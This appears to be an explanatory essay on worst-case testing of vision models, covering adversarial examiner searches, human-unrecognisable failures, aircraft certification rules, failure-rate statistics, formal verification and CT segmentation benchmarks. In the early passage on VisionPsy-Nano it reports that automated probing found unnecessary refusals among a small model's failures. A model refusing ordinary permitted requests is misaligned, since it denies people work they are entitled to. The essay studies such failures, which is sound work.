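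In *Differences That Matter* (2025), which Yuille also co-authored, Liu, Mao and colleagues trained a multimodal model as an "auditor". It writes difficult questions, as well as instructions for generating or editing images, and is rewarded when the target model disagrees with a group of other models. Against the 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2, 91.1% of the auditor's attempts exposed an error after training, up from 21.4% before. These figures measure the auditor's skill at finding errors, not the model's error rate in ordinary use. In the auditor's tests, the 28-billion-parameter version was worse than the small one at counting and recognising colours on difficult cases, although it is better on most benchmarks.

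Developers have begun to use such searches while building models. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a larger model repeatedly tests a small one with questions, starting from a list of suspected weaknesses. Over several rounds, the search replaced every item on this list and found kinds of failure it had not covered, including unnecessary refusals and gibberish arithmetic.

### Weak searches

The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure a search finds, and may be much worse. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used a stronger search to retest published defences against adversarial attacks. One defence's accuracy fell from 75% under the weaker attack to 0% under the stronger one, because the defence had made errors harder to find without removing them.

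The ShapeNet results have the same problem. After 100 steps, reinforcement learning had not lowered AlexNet's score, while Bayesian optimisation had cut it to 43.58%. By 500 steps, reinforcement learning had lowered the score much further than Bayesian optimisation had. A tester could therefore report a score as low as 2% or as high as 66% for the same network, depending on the search method and when the search stopped. The two methods may also have done different amounts of work per step, since reinforcement learning used batches of 32 images.

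The published algorithm also differs from the formula because it returns the loss at the last step instead of the highest loss over all conditions. Bayesian optimisation sometimes tries conditions because their loss is uncertain, so the last image may be easier than an earlier one, and the final scores may overstate the model's performance. Keeping the highest loss found so far would fix this with almost no extra computation.

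Later work confirms that a stronger search finds more failures. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one multimodal model to generate questions that another would get wrong. The target model, Qwen3-VL-8B, failed 29.4% of the valid questions when the questioner had 3 billion parameters and 39.0% when it had 7 billion.

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) returned to rendered scenes and searched them much more extensively. They ran six search methods, with a million images each, on small networks they had trained, and kept the largest error found. They say they still cannot determine whether a search has converged, because nothing guarantees that errors change smoothly from one scene to the next. They also ran a single search against each of three leading vision models. SAM 3D Body, which estimates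 human poses, misplaced joints by more than a metre on average in its worst scene. For SAM 3, which outlines objects named in a text prompt, the worst error on chairs was more than 270 times the median.

### Failures that people might share

Shu and colleagues require that a person could still name the object under every permitted condition, but they report no test with people. The camera could go directly above or below an object. They explain that models did badly on barrels and bowls because both look like plain round shapes from below, which suggests that a person couldn't name the object from some of those views either.

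Taking a maximum makes this more serious than in an ordinary test. If 1% of the views of a bowl are unrecognisable, they can lower its average accuracy by at most one percentage point, but a good search will find them and record a complete failure. So it isn't clear how much of AlexNet's fall to 2.27% is due to the network itself.

Later researchers took more care over this, in different ways:

- **Ruling out bad scenes.** PoseExaminer rejects poses that a human body can't take. Nugent and Deng exclude scenes in which, for example, only a chair's legs are visible. They still describe some of the worst cases that they found as hard for people to make out.
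- **Checking by hand.** Augustin and colleagues labelled a sample of the pictures that had fooled PaliGemma. The object was actually present in 5.2% and the case was ambiguous in another 7.8%. That is much cleaner than POPE, an existing benchmark, where 25.5% of PaliGemma's supposed false alarms did contain the object.
- **Asking other models.** The auditor's training assumes that a question is fair if the other models agree on the answer. This is cheap, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. Jain and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and people agreed with it about whether the target had failed in only 75% of sampled cases.

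With agreement that low, a failure rate of 39% or 48% is a rough figure. Showing people the worst images and recording how often they get them right would be a more direct check than any of these.

### Comparing models that sit different tests

Unlike a benchmark, an adversarial examiner gives each model its own images, so a lower score could mean a weaker model or a more successful search. Shu and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that different models have different weaknesses, so a fixed test set no longer makes sense. They compare a benchmark to a standardised test, with general questions that suit everyone, and their examiner to an interviewer who can pursue a topic that a candidate seems unsure of.

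Good evidence supports the premise. The pictures Augustin and colleagues found by searching for PaliGemma's errors fooled other models between 9% and 60% of the time, depending on the model. But the analogy works better for judging one candidate than for ranking several, because ranking requires interviewers who are equally tough on everyone.

Some searches find more failures than others, and this can change which model ranks higher. Uesato and colleagues compared two defences on a standard set of small images. Under the original attacks, one had 75% accuracy and the other 47%. Under their stronger search, the first fell below 10% and the second hardly changed, which reversed the order. The results of Jain and colleagues include a smaller reversal. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL failed more often than the 7-billion version with the weaker questioner (47.6% against 44.6%), but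 less often with the stronger questioner (51.3% against 54.3%).

PoseExaminer uses the same search settings for every model, which is a sensible minimum but doesn't ensure that the search works equally well on each. Researchers can also turn the failures into a new fixed test, as Augustin and colleagues did with pictures that two further models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2, had got wrong. PaliGemma 2 correctly answered that the object was absent for 40.9% of these pictures, compared with 97.3% on POPE. The new test can't fairly rank the models whose errors were used to build it, and it will miss weaknesses that only later models have.

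Nugent and Deng have the most convincing solution so far. They search for each network's worst scenes separately and then test every network on the worst scenes found for all the others. With 25 networks, the combined searches cover 150 million images per task. This prevents a network from looking good just because its own search went badly, although all the searches could still miss the same failure.

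Nugent and Deng also found that the networks with the lower median error can have the higher worst error. For human pose, networks trained on random scenes had a median error of 16 millimetres and a worst error of 742, compared with 27 and 389 for networks trained on scenes chosen by a search. These were small networks tested on simple rendered scenes, and Nugent and Deng leave open whether the advantage of training on searched scenes carries over to photographs.

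## The comparison with aircraft and software testing

Yuille and Liu make the comparison with engineering in one sentence of their 2018 survey. They propose that if a vision model is well structured, as compositional models are, testers can use its structure to work out how it will fail. They add that engineers test aeroplanes and software in a similar way, "by systematically identifying their weak points", but they give no example and cite no engineering source. The essay in The Gradient doesn't mention aircraft and suggests only that explicit structure may make an algorithm's failures easier to diagnose. The abstract of the 2021 journal version doesn't mention engineering practice either.

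Yuille and Liu's comparison with aircraft testing applies to models whose structure a tester can inspect. The adversarial examiner is a different kind of test because it needs only a model's outputs.

### Haralick's earlier complaint

In the early 1990s, Robert Haralick of the University of Washington asked for an engineering basis for computer vision. In *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision*, he complained that researchers published algorithms to show that a task was possible and seldom measured how well the algorithms performed. He called this "an awful state of affairs" for the engineers who had to build working systems. An engineer who runs several algorithms in sequence can't predict the performance of the whole without knowing how each one turns errors in its input into errors in its output.

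Haralick's remedy is to start with ideal images, on which a sound algorithm should make no mistakes, and degrade them by controlled amounts. The tester averages the score over variables such as the object's position, but reports it separately for each level of contrast, noise, clutter or occlusion. This gives a curve of error against difficulty, which is more informative than an average or a single worst case. The later tests of stereo algorithms on progressively shinier screens are close to this design.

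Haralick also saw that testers could try only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and suggested a Latin square, a design that spreads a limited number of trials evenly over the values of each variable. In this protocol the tester decides beforehand how often it is acceptable to pass an algorithm that doesn't meet its requirements, because that rate determines how many images the test needs.

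### How regulators approve a large aircraft

The American (Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations) and European (CS-25) rules for large aeroplanes are very similar on the points that matter here. Designers first work out the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service. The structure must bear this load without harmful permanent bending, and 1.5 times this load for at least three seconds without breaking.

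In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in this test at about 1.45 times the limit load. Airbus used the measurements to calibrate its computer model of the wing, then used the model to show that the reinforced production wing would be strong enough. The test was useful for other wings because the engineers understood the structure well enough to calculate what the result implied for them.

Regulators treat systems such as flight controls differently. Engineers list the ways in which a system could fail and classify each by its effect. Official guidance then sets a maximum average probability per flight hour:

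| Effect of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

The European guidance explains where the last figure comes from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided that rate equally among them.

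Engineers check this by calculating the probability from the design and the failure rates of its components, rather than by flying a billion hours. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

Certification therefore combines worst-case tests with knowledge of the design and with probabilities. Aircraft rules use both worst cases and averages, whereas Yuille and Liu associate engineering with worst cases alone. The rules require more harmful failures to be rarer, which is close to the cost-weighted average discussed earlier.

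### How a vision model differs from a wing

A wing that holds at 150% of the limit load will also hold at 100%, so one extreme test covers every smaller load of the same kind, though fatigue from repeated loads needs separate tests. Images have no such order, so passing a hard case doesn't guarantee passing the cases around it. The sofa detector, for example, was perfect from two directions and much worse from the one between them. The comparison works better for a single hazard factor, such as shininess, where errors usually rise with severity. Yuille and Liu accept that for most visual tasks it is very hard to reduce the possible failures to a few such factors.

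Backup systems are also less effective if they share weaknesses. If two deep networks each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. If the second network instead misses half of the pedestrians that the first one misses, this will happen once in 20,000 cases. Shared errors are a real concern, since the pictures that Augustin and colleagues found by attacking one model could also fool others.

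Software is a closer comparison to a vision algorithm than a wing is. Aviation regulators consider it infeasible to estimate how many software errors remain after testing, so they ask for a stricter development process as the possible harm increases, rather than a probability of errors. At the strictest level, developers must trace the code to written requirements, and their tests must exercise every decision in it. They must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

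A deep network could meet the rule about decisions almost trivially without being any safer. Its code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and its behaviour depends on millions of learned parameters that correspond to no written requirement. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) illustrates the difference with automatic braking. In ordinary software, a designer decides how the car should respond to its speed and radar readings, and reviewers can check that decision in the code before anyone drives the car. A learned system arrives at its response during use, when it is too late for further testing.

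### European guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for this kind of system. It published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. It covers systems that learn from data, with or without labels, and is meant to prepare the industry for AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2) (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

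The proposal is a general framework. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second consultation would follow in 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September 2026 as still moving toward such rules. In a conference paper that month, EASA (2026) listed a proposed third issue of its technical guidance.

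The rulemaking builds on the second issue, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Developers who follow it define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is allowed to work. They then have to show that their data represent that domain and verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions. This process is closer to Yuille's proposal than to an ordinary benchmark score. The operational design domain also provides an agreed statement of which cases are admissible, which Yuille and Liu leave vague.

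### Inferring a failure rate from trials without failures

Suppose that a system fails each independent trial with probability p. The chance that it gets through N trials without failing is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Three thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the system fails at most once in a thousand trials. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/N.

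Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

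Commercial fleets have made the first of these distances more attainable. Waymo passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. But miles driven after deployment can't justify the decision to deploy the cars. The calculation also strictly applies only to one fixed system, so a substantial software update restarts the count unless the developer can show that the old results still apply.

Aviation's target is much harder to verify by direct testing. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Certification therefore depends heavily on knowledge of the design, which is why the lack of comparable knowledge about deep networks is a serious problem.

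The 3/N rule doesn't apply to an adversarial examiner's search, because the examiner chooses the images instead of drawing them independently from normal use. A search that finds no failures in 500 steps therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is below 0.6%, and a stronger search might have found one. If the examiner does find an admissible image that the model gets wrong, that refutes any claim that the model is reliable over the whole tested range, but it doesn't show how often such images occur.

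A tester can get an estimate of the failure rate from deliberately difficult trials by weighting them, a method known as importance sampling. Let p(s) be how often conditions s occur in use and q(s) how often the test includes them. The estimated failure rate is then

(1/N) × [the sum of p(s)/q(s) over the trials that failed]

If foggy nights make up 1% of driving but half of the test, each failure on a foggy night counts as 0.02 of a failure. With this weighting, a test that concentrates on likely failures can need far fewer trials than random driving. However, the tester has to know how common each condition is, and every condition that occurs in use must have some chance of being selected, or the estimate will omit the failures it causes.

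### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that no input in a defined set causes a failure. One method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take, layer by layer, up to the final scores. For example, if a unit outputs the larger of 0 and 2a − b, and a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for any other label, no input in the set can cause an error. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so this method can fail to prove that a set is free of errors even when it is. More exact methods take much longer.

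For images, the set is usually one photograph and every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A proof covers every image in that set, but it doesn't cover a different photograph, such as one of the same pedestrian from behind.

Aviation is a more favourable case for verification. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) verified properties of networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. The researchers could therefore write requirements directly in terms of the inputs, such as how the network should respond when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 inputs, and nobody can write down a formula for which combinations show a pedestrian. Faster verifiers would make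 larger networks easier to check, but they would not provide that formula.

### Compositional networks under occlusion

Yuille and Liu expect structured models to be easier to diagnose and so harder to fool. Yuille's group has tested part of this idea on partly hidden objects. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017), the source of the monkey-and-guitar example, describes an early stress test in which neither the compositional method nor the deep network had been trained on occluded images.

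A later design, the compositional network, keeps the early layers of a deep network and replaces the last ones. Yuille explains in the lecture slides that the new part learns which features are likely at each position on an object, and that many of these features resemble detectors for parts such as wheels. It also has a simple model of what the object does not look like. Where this second model fits better than the first, the network treats the object as hidden there and can mark the location of whatever is covering it.

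In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Kortylewski, He, Yuille and colleagues tested the design on photographs of vehicles. With 60% to 80% of the vehicle hidden, the compositional network named it correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 63% for a standard deep network. After both networks had trained on extra images with objects pasted over the vehicles, the figures were about 90% and 81%.

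This is good evidence that explicit structure helps with occlusion, although more varied training data removed over half of the gap. It doesn't show that anyone can predict the network's failures. To show that, researchers would have to use the model's structure to list images it should get wrong, and then test it on them. The map of hidden regions helps somewhat to explain an error afterwards, but the features still come from a deep network whose weaknesses are no easier to inspect than before.

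### Medical scans from other hospitals

Yuille and Liu describe medicine as a field that suits deep networks but where worst cases matter. Yuille calls detecting pancreatic tumours in computed tomography (CT) scans an "ideal domain" for deep networks, with results approaching those of an expert radiologist. Yuille and Liu give a missed tumour as an example of a rare but disastrous error, and Shu and colleagues list medicine among the fields where worst-case testing is especially important.

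These positions are compatible, because how much images vary is separate from how much harm an error does. Low variation makes it easier to collect a representative test set, but a missed cancer is just as serious and some patients are still unusual. Yuille and Liu illustrate a stable context by saying that the pancreas is always very close to the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. But a standard operation for pancreatic cancer removes part of the pancreas and most or all of the duodenum, so scans taken after the surgery may not fit this pattern.

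The field has at least begun to test across hospitals on a large scale. *Touchstone Benchmark* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Yuille also co-wrote, tested programs that outline nine abdominal structures in CT scans. The team supplied 5,195 training scans from 76 hospitals and tested on 5,903 scans from 11 others. The inventors of 19 algorithms trained their own programs, which gave each method a fair chance of good training. The Touchstone team ran the tests independently, so developers could not tune their programs to the test scans.

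The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the program's outline and the reference outline, divided by their combined size. A perfect match scores 100. On the 5,160 test scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital, the best program, MedNeXt, averaged 89.2. Several others came within a point, while an older design called UNETR averaged 64.4. MedNeXt scored 96.3 on the liver but 83.3 on the pancreas.

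The best programs therefore worked fairly well at a hospital that had contributed no training data, which supports Yuille's view that medicine is a favourable field. The test is less broad than the number of hospitals suggests, since about 87% of the test scans came from Johns Hopkins. It also measured how well the programs outlined organs, not how well they detected tumours, and a Dice score is a poor guide to the errors that would matter most. A program that left out a 1-millilitre tumour but otherwise outlined an 80-millilitre pancreas perfectly would still score 99.4.
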